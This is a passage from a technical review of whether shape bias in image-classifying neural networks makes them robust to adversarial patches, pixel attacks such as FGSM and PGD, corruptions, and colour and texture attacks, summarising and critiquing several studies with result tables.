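| Network | Shape bias | Error with own pattern | Correct answers lost: own pattern | DenseNet-121's pattern | VGG-19's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 22% | 92.5% | 90% | 55% | 34% |
| Shape-ResNet | 20.5% | 88.2% | 85% | 49% | 31% |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 34.7% | 91.7% | 89% | 34% | 18% |
| SIN-trained | 81% | 92.4% | 87% | 17% | 8% |

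Shape bias gave almost no protection against a pattern fitted to the network. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) lost 87% of its correct answers and the ordinary one lost 90%. Shape-ResNet lost the least, although it has no more shape bias than the ordinary network. Co and colleagues conclude that training on SIN shifts the weakness to a different set of features rather than removing it. Attacks aimed at a chosen class support this. The researchers made one pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and most of these patterns produced their class on 50 to 70% of photographs, with the ordinary network, the SIN-trained one and the one trained on both datasets.

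The results differ for patterns made for other networks. Co and colleagues note that the SIN-trained network resisted these best, but they qualify this by pointing to its high error rate on unaltered photographs. Its advantage looks larger when that error rate is taken out. The pattern made for DenseNet-121 caused the ordinary network to misclassify 55% of the photographs it had classified correctly without the pattern, compared with only 17% for the SIN-trained network. The network trained on both datasets fell in between.

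The ordinary ResNet-50's pattern destroyed 14% of the SIN-trained network's correct answers, while the SIN-trained network's pattern destroyed 43% of the ordinary network's. If the patterns transferred poorly only because the networks had learned different features, transfer should be about equally poor in both directions. The SIN-trained network seems less sensitive to patterns that weren't fitted to it, much as it coped better with random noise in the tests by Geirhos and colleagues. Part of the difference may also arise because the photographs that a 60%-accurate network gets right are probably the easy ones, which are harder to attack.

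The same experiment is consistent with Shape-ResNet's low measured shape bias. The pattern made for the ordinary network raised Shape-ResNet's error rate to 81.9%, compared with 63.3% for the network trained on both datasets. The patterns made for Shape-ResNet and for the ordinary network also look much alike. Co and colleagues suspect that the final fine-tuning on ImageNet displaced what Shape-ResNet had learned from SIN.

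Because the patterns transfer imperfectly between networks, Co and colleagues also tried an ensemble that averages the class probabilities of the ordinary network, the SIN-trained one and the one trained on both datasets. On unaltered photographs, the ensemble was about as accurate as the ordinary network (76.0% against 76.1%). Its accuracy fell to 20.4% under the pattern that damaged it most, while its three members fell to between 7.5% and 8.3% under theirs. This comparison is biased towards the ensemble, because each member faced a pattern fitted to it, while the ensemble faced only patterns fitted to single networks. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could fit a pattern to its averaged probabilities.

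### Training on both labels

Comparisons with the SIN-trained network always suffer from its low accuracy on ordinary photographs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, avoided this by adding conflicting images to the ordinary ones instead of replacing them. They paired ImageNet training photographs at random and used AdaIN, the fast form of style transfer, to give one photograph the texture of the other. Unlike the paintings used for SIN, the second photograph has a class label of its own, so there are two labels to choose from, and Li and colleagues mixed them:

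y = γ y_s + (1 − γ) y_t

where y_s is the label of the photograph that supplied the shape and y_t the label of the one that supplied the texture. They set γ to 0.8, so an image of a chimpanzee with lemon texture counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. They call the resulting network debiased. With γ = 1 the same images train what they call a shape-biased network, and with γ = 0 a texture-biased one.

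The debiased networks did better than ordinary ones on every test. ImageNet-A in the table is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ImageNet networks usually get wrong. All figures are accuracies except those for ImageNet-C, which are error scores, so lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Debiased ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Debiased ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
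| ImageNet-A | 2.0% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| ImageNet-C error | 75.0 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4% | 17.4% | 11.3% | 22.4% |
| FGSM attack | 17.1% | 27.4% | 25.2% | 39.6% |

The SIN-trained network in the same comparison has far more shape bias than any network in the table, yet it kept only 5.6% accuracy under the attack, so the last row doesn't show on its own that shape bias helps. An ensemble of the shape-biased and texture-biased ResNet-50s kept 20.4%, just 3.3 points more than the ordinary network.

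### Why one step is a weak test

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes the image once:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L(x) gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by ε in that direction. Li and colleagues set ε to 16/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

However, the gradient describes the loss only near the original image. Suppose that moving a distance d in the gradient's direction changes the loss by d(8 − d). The loss is rising at d = 0, so FGSM takes its single step of 16, which changes the loss by 16 × (−8) = −128 and leaves the network more confident in the right answer than before. An attacker who took steps of 1 and checked the gradient each time would stop at d = 4, where the loss has risen by 16. A network can therefore score better against FGSM because its loss curves more sharply, even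 if it is no harder to fool.

PGD (projected gradient descent) is the usual remedy. It repeats the gradient step many times and, after each step, cuts back any change that exceeds ε. Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with both methods, with ε set to 8/255. FGSM reduced the network's accuracy from 88.7% to 35.9%, and 40 steps of PGD reduced it to 1.8%.

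Part of the debiased ResNet-50's gain under FGSM could have come from something other than a better use of shape. In Li and colleagues' own results, a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and MoEx, two ways of blending pairs of training examples, kept 41.0% accuracy under FGSM, compared with the debiased network's 27.4%. Yet the CutMix and MoEx network's accuracy on SIN was 5.0%, below the ordinary network's 7.4%, so a better use of shape can't explain its FGSM score.

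### The same networks under an iterative attack

Gavrikov and Keuper used 40 steps of PGD to attack Li and colleagues' ResNet-50s and the three networks of Geirhos and colleagues. They set a very low limit of 0.5/255, half of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store, because the accuracy of networks without adversarial training collapses under larger changes. Even at this limit, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 18.4%, about the same as that of Li and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 under FGSM with a limit 32 times as high.

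The SIN scores below come from an easier, 16-category version of SIN, and the ImageNet-C scores are accuracies. The last column divides accuracy under attack by accuracy without it. For Shape-ResNet and the network trained on both datasets, the shape bias again comes from the earlier study.

| Network | Shape bias | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Accuracy under PGD | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
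| Ordinary | 21% | 37.1% | 41.1% | 18.4% | 24% |
| Texture-biased (Li) | 20% | 35.5% | 41.8% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Debiased (Li) | 26% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 26.0% | 34% |
| Shape-biased (Li) | 28% | 64.5% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 33% |
| Shape-ResNet | 20.5% | 45.0% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 28% |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 34.7% | 91.0% | 46.9% | 22.5% | 30% |
| SIN-trained | 81% | 90.9% | 39.8% | 12.3% | 20% |

The debiased network keeps its gain under the better attack, at least at this tiny limit. Li and colleagues' three networks allow an unusually clean comparison, because they were trained on the same kind of images and differ only in the labels. Labelling the conflicting images by texture left robustness slightly below the ordinary level, while giving the shape label all or most of the weight raised it by 7 to 8 points. On ImageNet-A, the shape-biased and debiased networks scored 3.0% and 3.4%, against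 2.3% for the texture-biased one. So learning to recognise shapes under a foreign texture seems to help a little.

It is much less clear that a preference for shape is what helps. The "shape-biased" network has a shape bias of only 28%, and the debiased one 26%. Li and colleagues used separate normalisation settings for ordinary and conflicting images during training and kept only the settings for ordinary images at test time, which may explain why so little of the preference carries over. Both networks did get better at using shape. They recognised about 28% of the drawings in a sketch collection, compared with 24% for the ordinary and texture-biased networks. The SIN-trained network, the only one in the table that mostly follows shape, had the lowest accuracy under attack of all 48 networks in the study. Much of that is due to its low accuracy before the attack, but it also kept a slightly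 smaller share of that accuracy than the ordinary network.

A possible reason is that a network can use shape and still depend on fine detail. When Gavrikov and Keuper removed different amounts of fine detail from ImageNet photographs by blurring them, the ordinary network kept 63% of its accuracy on average and the SIN-trained network kept 56%. If the SIN-trained network depends on sharp edges, as Geirhos and colleagues suggested, small pixel changes can still disturb the information it uses.

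### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

A few networks can't show whether robustness generally rises with shape bias, so Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48. All had the same ResNet-50 design and were trained only on ImageNet photographs. Fifteen came from a series of adversarially trained networks. The other 33 included networks trained on altered versions of those photographs, networks first trained without labels, and networks trained with newer recipes for high accuracy. Earlier studies had often compared networks of different designs, so an effect of design could have been mistaken for an effect of shape bias.

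Gavrikov and Keuper report a rank correlation of 0.47 between shape bias and accuracy under PGD across all 48 networks. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. There was no significant correlation within either the 33 networks without adversarial training or the 15 with it. The overall correlation thus comes mainly from the difference between the two groups, because adversarially trained networks tend to have more shape bias and resist PGD far better.

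In the group without adversarial training, shape bias and accuracy under attack were sometimes badly mismatched. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort the training images in many ways, had a shape bias of 52% and kept 40.4% accuracy under attack. A network trained with one of the newer recipes had a shape bias of only 17% but kept 39.9%, while the SIN-trained network had a shape bias of 81% and kept 12.3%. The DeepAugment and AugMix network is another reason to be cautious about FGSM results. Li and colleagues found it barely better than an ordinary ResNet-50 under that attack (18.8% against 17.1%) and clearly worse than their debiased network. Under PGD, however, it beat the debiased network by 14 points.

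Although the adversarially trained networks show no correlation, their results follow a curve. The table shows the five networks trained against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value.

| Limit in training | Shape bias | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.7% | 65.1% | 88% |
| 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
| 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% | 65.3% | 94% |
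| 4/255 | 62% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 96% |
| 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

Accuracy under attack peaks at a moderate shape bias and then drops. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best, though they warn that the correlation could be spurious because the top performers are all adversarially trained. The last two columns show that the networks with the most shape bias kept a larger share of their accuracy than the others. A simpler explanation is therefore that they scored lower under attack because they were less accurate before it.

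Within this series, robustness, measured as the share kept, rises with shape bias. But the limit used in training rises with both, and it is the obvious cause of the robustness, because these networks were trained on the same kind of attack used to test them. Why such training also increases shape bias is a separate question. The 33 other networks are a better test of the third prediction, and among them shape bias is a poor predictor of how well a network resists small pixel changes.

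Reliance on coarse structure predicts robustness better. The correlation between the blur score and accuracy under PGD was 0.73 over all 48 networks and 0.53 among the 33 without adversarial training. This fits the idea that small pixel attacks work mainly through fine detail, but reliance on coarse structure doesn't fully explain robustness either. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that networks trained to depend much more on coarse structure gained only modest robustness.

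### A defence built on edges

Borji draws the opposite conclusion, that shape is the key to robust networks, and calls texture bias perhaps the main reason for adversarial vulnerability. Borji observes that small pixel changes leave an object's edges nearly intact. The paper therefore gives networks an edge map as an extra input alongside the image and trains them adversarially on both. To classify a new image, the system discards any edge map supplied with it, computes a new one from the image and uses the two together.

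Under a 40-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, this system had 66.1% accuracy, compared with 45.0% for an adversarially trained network that received only the image as input. The average gain across ten image datasets, from handwritten digits to traffic signs, was about 29 points against PGD and 5 points against FGSM.

These are large gains, but the attack did not target the complete system. It altered the edge map along with the image, and the system then replaced the altered map with a newly computed one. When Borji left the attacked edge map in place, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 66.1% to 15.5%, well below that of the network without edges. Recomputing the map may have restored useful information about shape, or it may only have removed part of the attack's changes.

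An attacker who knew about the recomputation would look for image changes that also alter the new edge map. This is hard with the Canny detector Borji used, because it marks each pixel as edge or not edge and so gives no useful gradient. To get around this, Borji tried replacing Canny with a smooth neural edge detector and, separately, with a network trained to imitate Canny. The attack fooled both substitute systems, but the resulting images mostly failed to fool a classifier that used the real detector.

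Both were transfer attacks on a simpler classifier that saw only edges, one with ten ImageNet classes and one with handwritten digits. Borji reasons that the full system would do at least as well because it was more robust in the other tests. That doesn't follow, since the attack ignored the recomputation in those tests. A stronger attack would run the real detector at every step, use the smooth substitute only to estimate the gradient, and target the image and its edges together. Another test used the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, as Bhattad and colleagues did, but ran it for only ten iterations to save computing time.

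Even if the defence held up, it would be indirect evidence about shape bias. Borji treats adding an edge map as a way of increasing shape bias, but a network that receives edges can still follow texture when the two conflict. The full system also uses adversarial training, which by itself raised the image-only network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 1.8% to 45.0% under the same attack.

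## Whether shape bias itself causes robustness

A training method can make a network both more shape-biased and more robust without the first change causing the second. Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), for example, breaks the link between texture and class, but it also makes the training images far more varied. Either change could explain why a network trained on SIN is more robust to noise. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need training methods that change shape bias and robustness by different amounts.

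### Edge maps and painted images

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues made this comparison in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, using several altered versions of the photographs:

- SIN images
- edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the edges in each photograph, without texture or colour
- stylized edges, which are edge maps redrawn in the styles of paintings
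- overlays, which average a photograph with its stylized edge map, so that the original texture remains partly visible

Each network trained for 75 epochs on altered images and then for 75 more on both altered images and ordinary photographs. One network switched from edge maps to SIN images between the two stages. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so low accuracy does not complicate this comparison as it does results for the SIN-trained network of Geirhos and colleagues.

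The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those classifications, and the networks' average accuracy on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Overlays | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
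| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then SIN | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| SIN | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |

The edge-map network gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network but was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. The overlay network was the most robust, although it had the least shape bias of the five networks trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

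They also describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the SIN network, but this depends on the measure. The edge-map network gave more shape answers, and it lost more accuracy when the researchers cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shape but keeps local texture. But by the usual ratio, the SIN network has more shape bias, because it gave almost no texture answers. Comparing the edge-map and overlay networks gives safer evidence, since the edge-map network has more shape bias by either measure and is 17 points less robust.

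The edge-map network may also have had an unfair disadvantage. In its second stage of training, edge maps had only a hundredth of the weight of photographs, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on photographs. SIN images had full weight, so any robustness learned from edges may have faded more than robustness learned from SIN.

The best-controlled comparison is between the SIN network and the one that switched from edge maps to SIN, because their second stages were the same. Replacing SIN with edge maps in the first stage raised shape answers from 34 to 62 and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 6 points. For ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes, the switched network also gave more shape answers but was 2.6 to 5.9 points less accurate on corrupted images.

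### How stylization could help without shape

Fog and noise change a picture's contrast, grain and sharpness without moving the object. Stylization changes the same properties in thousands of ways but keeps the label. Training on such pictures favours features that still work when the surface looks different, and some of those features may be textures. In an overlay, fur is still visible under the brushwork. A network can therefore learn to recognise fur through a distracting pattern, and later through noise, without relying more on outlines.

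Two other results from Mummadi and colleagues fit this account. Styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings, so the pictures don't need to look exotic. Robustness fell when the overlays were close to pure photographs or pure stylized edges.

The researchers then tested how much of an ordinary network has to change. Its normalisation layers rescale each filter's response x as

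y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the responses. Training sets γ and β, which turn each filter's contribution up or down. The researchers retrained only these two sets of numbers and left the filters alone. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining on SIN images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on a set of 400 cue-conflict images.

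An ordinary network therefore already has filters that are useful for shape and for corrupted images, but gives them little weight. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that the inner layers of texture-biased networks still represent shape. It also means that modest reweighting can increase shape bias or robustness, so a training method could easily increase both at once. The network had trained on blurred images, so its gain on blur is not robustness to an unfamiliar distortion.

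None of these experiments included an attack, so they concern only robustness to corruptions.

### Results that depend on the distortion

Two studies from 2024 also found that shape bias predicts robustness poorly. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with half of its images replaced by edge maps or similar pictures of shape, and another with half replaced by images cut into squares and shuffled. The shape-trained network had higher average accuracy over 15 corruptions (45.6% against 41.3%), but the texture-trained network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends an object's outline.

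Qiu and colleagues also attacked several networks with FGSM, a one-step pixel attack, at a limit of 0.03. Accuracy under attack was 35.0% for an ordinary network, 40.8% for one trained with stylized images and 47.8% for one trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels. Mixup helped more than stylization even though it has no obvious connection with shape. Qiu and colleagues' own system, which has separate parts for shape, texture and both and weighs them differently for each image, reached 59.3%. A version whose three parts all had the same training reached 57.1%, so specialising in shape or texture added little, at least against this weak attack.

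Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained 40 ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes. One had ordinary training, and the other 39 each had a different alteration added to their training images, such as rotation, rain or reduced brightness. Networks with more shape bias tended to do worse on images with noise, blur and similar damage, but usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style. The second trend is partly built into the test, because one of the five style collections consists of the same cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. The study did not include adversarial attacks.

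### Adversarial training increases shape bias

Shape bias can also be a consequence of training for robustness. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three networks. During adversarial training, each change δ had to satisfy

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²) ≤ 3

where the sum runs over all 150,528 colour values in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, the largest allowed change would alter each value by about 0.008, or two steps of an ordinary 8-bit image.

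| Network | Shape bias, ordinary | Shape bias, adversarially trained | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary | ImageNet accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 57.9% |

The training images kept their own textures, and nothing in the training rewarded shape directly, so adversarial training must produce the shape bias indirectly. This would explain the overall correlation between shape bias and robustness among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 ResNet-50s.

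The change also appears in other tests. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen tested both versions of ResNet-50 on altered copies of photographs that both had classified correctly. When they removed texture by reducing the photographs to pure black and white, the ordinary network classified 17.0% correctly and the adversarially trained one 53.9%. When they removed shape by shuffling squares of the photographs, the ordinary network did better, at 58.0% against 34.5%.

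This stronger reliance on shape did not make the networks generally robust. On ImageNet-C versions of the same photographs, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 48.8% for ResNet-50 and from 58.3% to 38.8% for GoogLeNet. Only AlexNet improved, from 35.1% to 44.9%.

### Simple features inside shape-biased networks

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen found that shape-biased networks had fewer units that detect whole objects, rather than more, as might be expected. They used Network Dissection, which compares where a unit responds in an image with regions that people have labelled, such as "dog" or "striped", and gives the unit the label that matches best. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors and increased the number of texture detectors by 34%, while the number of object detectors fell by 20% and of part detectors by 26%. The SIN-trained ResNet-50 of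 Geirhos and colleagues showed a similar shift.

Texture detectors can help a network recognise shapes. A unit labelled "spiralled", for instance, responds to round patterns and so to car wheels and clocks. The researchers switched off AlexNet's units one at a time and counted how many correct shape and texture answers changed. The texture units mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers in the ordinary network, but about equally for both in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's shape bias probably comes from how it combines simple features, since its units show no strong preference.

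Adversarially trained AlexNet has smoother first-layer filters, meaning that neighbouring weights are more alike, and this may be a direct reason for its robustness. Suppose noise adds 1 to one pixel and subtracts 1 from the next. A filter with weights 1 and 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the noise cancels out, while a filter with weights 1 and −1 gives 1 + 1 = 2. When tested, the smoother first layer let through much less random noise. Averaged over the whole network, adversarially trained models had smoother filters for AlexNet and GoogLeNet but slightly rougher ones for ResNet-50.

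The results for colour are mixed. The extra colour detectors fit Kihara and colleagues' finding that their adversarially trained network was especially sensitive to rotated hues. But many first-layer edge filters are black and white in adversarially trained AlexNet and coloured in the ordinary network. Counting detectors and filters can't establish how much either network depends on colour.

### Fine detail as a common cause

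In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper found a similar shift in more networks, which were trained against attacks with either the limit above or a limit on the largest change to any one value. The share of cue-conflict images that ResNet-50 classified by shape rose from 17.4% to 44.0% with the limit above and to 43.1% with the limit on any one value. It rose by about as much for a smaller and a wider ResNet, and from 25.6% to 46.8% for a vision transformer called XCiT-S12. These are shares of all the images, so the networks got better at naming the shape and did not merely give fewer texture answers.

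Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. A bear's outline consists largely of low frequencies, or coarse structure, while its fur consists mostly of medium and high frequencies, or fine detail. Small pixel attacks often change fine detail, so a network trained to withstand them learns to rely less on it, and so less on most textures. On this account, that reduced reliance causes both the robustness and the shape bias. The explanation also fits the adversarially trained ResNet-152's resistance to the texture attack of Bhattad and colleagues.

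The same networks became worse at handling other distortions. Adversarial training cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 83.6% to about 30% on low-contrast images, from 38.0% to about 26% on images with random noise, and from 95.6% to about 91% on images with false colours.

### Measuring the frequencies a network uses

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used noise to measure which spatial frequencies people and networks depend on for recognition. They made photographs grey, lowered the contrast and added noise within one octave, a band whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. Seven such bands covered the range from coarse to fine. If a little noise in one band ruins recognition, the person or network must depend on that band.

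For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50% in a 16-category task. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve through the seven results. The curve's width shows the range of frequencies a person or network depends on, and its peak shows the frequency at which they are most sensitive to noise. The curve was one octave wide for 14 people and between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide for 76 networks. Six octaves span a 64-fold range of frequencies, so noise far outside the human band can still reduce a network's accuracy.

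Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias. Band width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias across networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. People had the narrowest band and the strongest shape bias, which fits the trend.

The relation between width and adversarial robustness was the opposite. Among ten ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of adversarial training, those with wider bands were more robust. The three properties of the curve accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness, but with only ten networks, three unrelated properties would account for about a third of it by chance.

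The width of the band can't be a simple common cause of shape bias and robustness. Adversarial training widens the band while increasing both, but across networks in general, a wider band is associated with less shape bias. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, though this is hard to reconcile with their own series of adversarially trained networks. They say further experiments are needed to test whether the relation is causal.

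Networks without adversarial training provide little evidence on this question. The attack could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the full range, which leaves most of these networks with almost no accuracy to compare.

Reliance on coarse structure may still explain part of the robustness, since a network can respond to a wide range of frequencies but depend most on the low ones. However, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports only modest gains, so this reliance probably isn't the whole explanation.

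### Training modelled on infant vision

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs altered to mimic how human vision develops from birth to age 25. Early in training, the photographs were blurred and nearly grey, and they lacked faint patterns. They gradually became sharper and more colourful, and fainter patterns became visible.

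To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, the method splits each photograph into waves of different frequencies and deletes those with power below a threshold:

T = P_max β (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, C is human contrast sensitivity (from 0 to 1) at an age of t months, and β and λ are settings. At birth, with C near 0 and β set to 0.0001, the method deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The remaining waves mostly carry the picture's large-scale structure.

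Lu and colleagues tested three versions of DVD on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. DVD-P, the version tuned for accuracy, had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. DVD-B, the balanced version, had a shape bias of 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy. DVD-S, the version tuned for shape, reached a shape bias of 90%. The method also raised shape bias in eight other networks, including two vision transformers.

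DVD-B was also more robust. At the strongest settings tested, its accuracy under FGSM was 40%, compared with 17% for the ordinary network. Under PGD, which applies FGSM repeatedly, it was 39%, compared with 11%. Even these attacks were extremely weak, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image and half the limit that Gavrikov and Keuper used. The paper also lists three "black-box attacks", but these add random noise without searching for a change that fools the network, so they are closer to corruptions.

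The tests did not include colour or texture attacks. DVD-P would be a good network to try them on, because it combines a high shape bias with slightly better accuracy than the ordinary network.

Lu and colleagues treat the robustness as a benefit of shape-based vision, but their experiments don't isolate shape bias as the cause. Training with only the contrast limit gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for only the blur, and the contrast limit also contributed most to robustness. But the contrast limit deletes faint patterns during training, which could protect a network directly by teaching it not to depend on the faint detail that small attacks change.

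Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the effect of shape bias from that of training on altered images. They presented the same range of altered images in random order, and the network became less shape-biased than with the developmental order. Attacking both networks would be a good test, because both were trained on the same kinds of images but differ in shape bias. If they proved equally robust, the altered images would explain the robustness better than shape bias does.

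Networks with high shape bias may also differ in the kind of shape they can use. Lu and colleagues tested this with scenes whose parts form a larger figure, such as a market whose stalls and crowds outline a cat. DVD-S named the hidden figure in 36.2% of these pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images named the figure in only 14.3%, although such networks score highly on cue-conflict images.

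## Colour and texture attacks on shape-trained networks and vision transformers

Lu and colleagues did not test colour or texture attacks on their shape-biased networks, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on two other networks trained to counter texture bias. They ran the experiment, reported in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, mainly to compare their own attack, APA, with older ones. They fitted each attack to ViT-B, a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested the altered images on other networks. These included Shape-ResNet and the debiased ResNet-50 of Li and colleagues, both chosen as possible defences against such attacks.

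### What the attacks change

Four of the attacks mainly change colour, two change texture or fine detail, and two redraw the whole picture.

- The hue and saturation shift of Hosseini and Poovendran changes all the colours in a photograph together.
- cAdv recolours parts of the photograph.
- ColorFool recolours most regions freely but restrains itself on sky, water, plants and people, where viewers would notice odd colours.
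- NCF, the attack introduced in *Natural Color Fool*, picks realistic colours for each kind of thing in the photograph and shifts the whole picture towards that palette.
- tAdv adds faint texture from another photograph.
- DiffPGD-MI makes small pixel changes and then has an image generator redraw the result. Jiang and colleagues class it as a texture attack.
- ACA, from 2023, and APA both steer an image generator as it redraws the photograph, so they can change several properties at once.

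Only attacks that keep an object's shape can test the texture-bias explanation. Jiang and colleagues scored how well some of the attacks preserve an image's structure, on a scale where identical images score 1. cAdv scored 0.98, NCF 0.83 and the hue and saturation shift 0.79, but ACA scored only 0.61 and the two main versions of APA 0.67 and 0.69. Jiang and colleagues also observed that ACA disrupts the original structure. The success of ACA and APA is therefore poor evidence about texture bias, even though they are the strongest attacks in the comparison.

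The table shows how often each network misclassified the images. APA has two figures because Jiang and colleagues tested a faster version and a more precise one.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Shape-ResNet | Debiased ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 49.7% | 49.6% | 35.1% | 38.9% |
| cAdv | 26.1% | 25.3% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
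| ColorFool | 35.7% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 31.2% |
| NCF | 50.6% | 47.5% | 34.4% | 35.8% |
| tAdv | 25.8% | 25.4% | 16.4% | 11.3% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 44.2% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 19.7% |
| ACA | 60.2% | 60.8% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| APA | 67.5% / 75.4% | 68.7% / 75.5% | 64.5% / 72.4% | 45.6% / 42.1% |

The earlier study that introduced ACA gives identical figures for the three ResNets under ACA, tAdv and the four colour attacks, so the two studies provide only one independent measurement of these rates.

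### Shape-ResNet and the debiased network

Shape-ResNet did no better than the ordinary ResNet-50. Their error rates differ by 3.1 points at most, and usually by less than one. With 1,000 photographs, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about 3 points in either direction.

The texture-bias explanation predicts this result, because Shape-ResNet's measured shape bias of 20.5% is no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. The result therefore can't show whether shape bias protects a network, and the same is true of the result from Yang and colleagues' textured patches.

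The debiased ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary one under every attack, and for the colour attacks and tAdv the gap is too large to be chance. Some of the gap comes from the debiased network's lower error rate on unaltered photographs. The next table removes this effect by giving the share of originally correct answers that each attack made wrong, calculated as for Co and colleagues' patterns.

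| Attack | Correct answers lost: ordinary ResNet-50 | Correct answers lost: debiased ResNet-50 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 46% | 32% | 30% |
| cAdv | 21% | 13% | 39% |
| ColorFool | 31% | 17% | 45% |
| NCF | 47% | 32% | 33% |
| tAdv | 20% | 13% | 37% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 40% | 37% | 6% |

If the debiased network resisted these attacks because it relied less on texture, it should have gained most against tAdv. But its gain against tAdv is about the same as its gains against the colour attacks, which largely preserve texture. It also gained little against DiffPGD-MI. Gavrikov and Keuper measured its shape bias at only 26%, compared with 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That is a small difference to explain reductions of a third or more.

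The training images are a more plausible explanation. Style transfer usually copies colours along with texture, so a network that has learned to classify a lemon-textured chimpanzee as mostly a chimpanzee has probably also learned to recognise yellow chimpanzees. That would protect it against false colours whatever its shape bias. However, Stylized-ImageNet images also have false colours, and Kihara and colleagues found that adding them to a network's training improved its performance under rotated hues only slightly. Testing the debiased network on unattacked photographs with randomly rotated hues would help to settle this.

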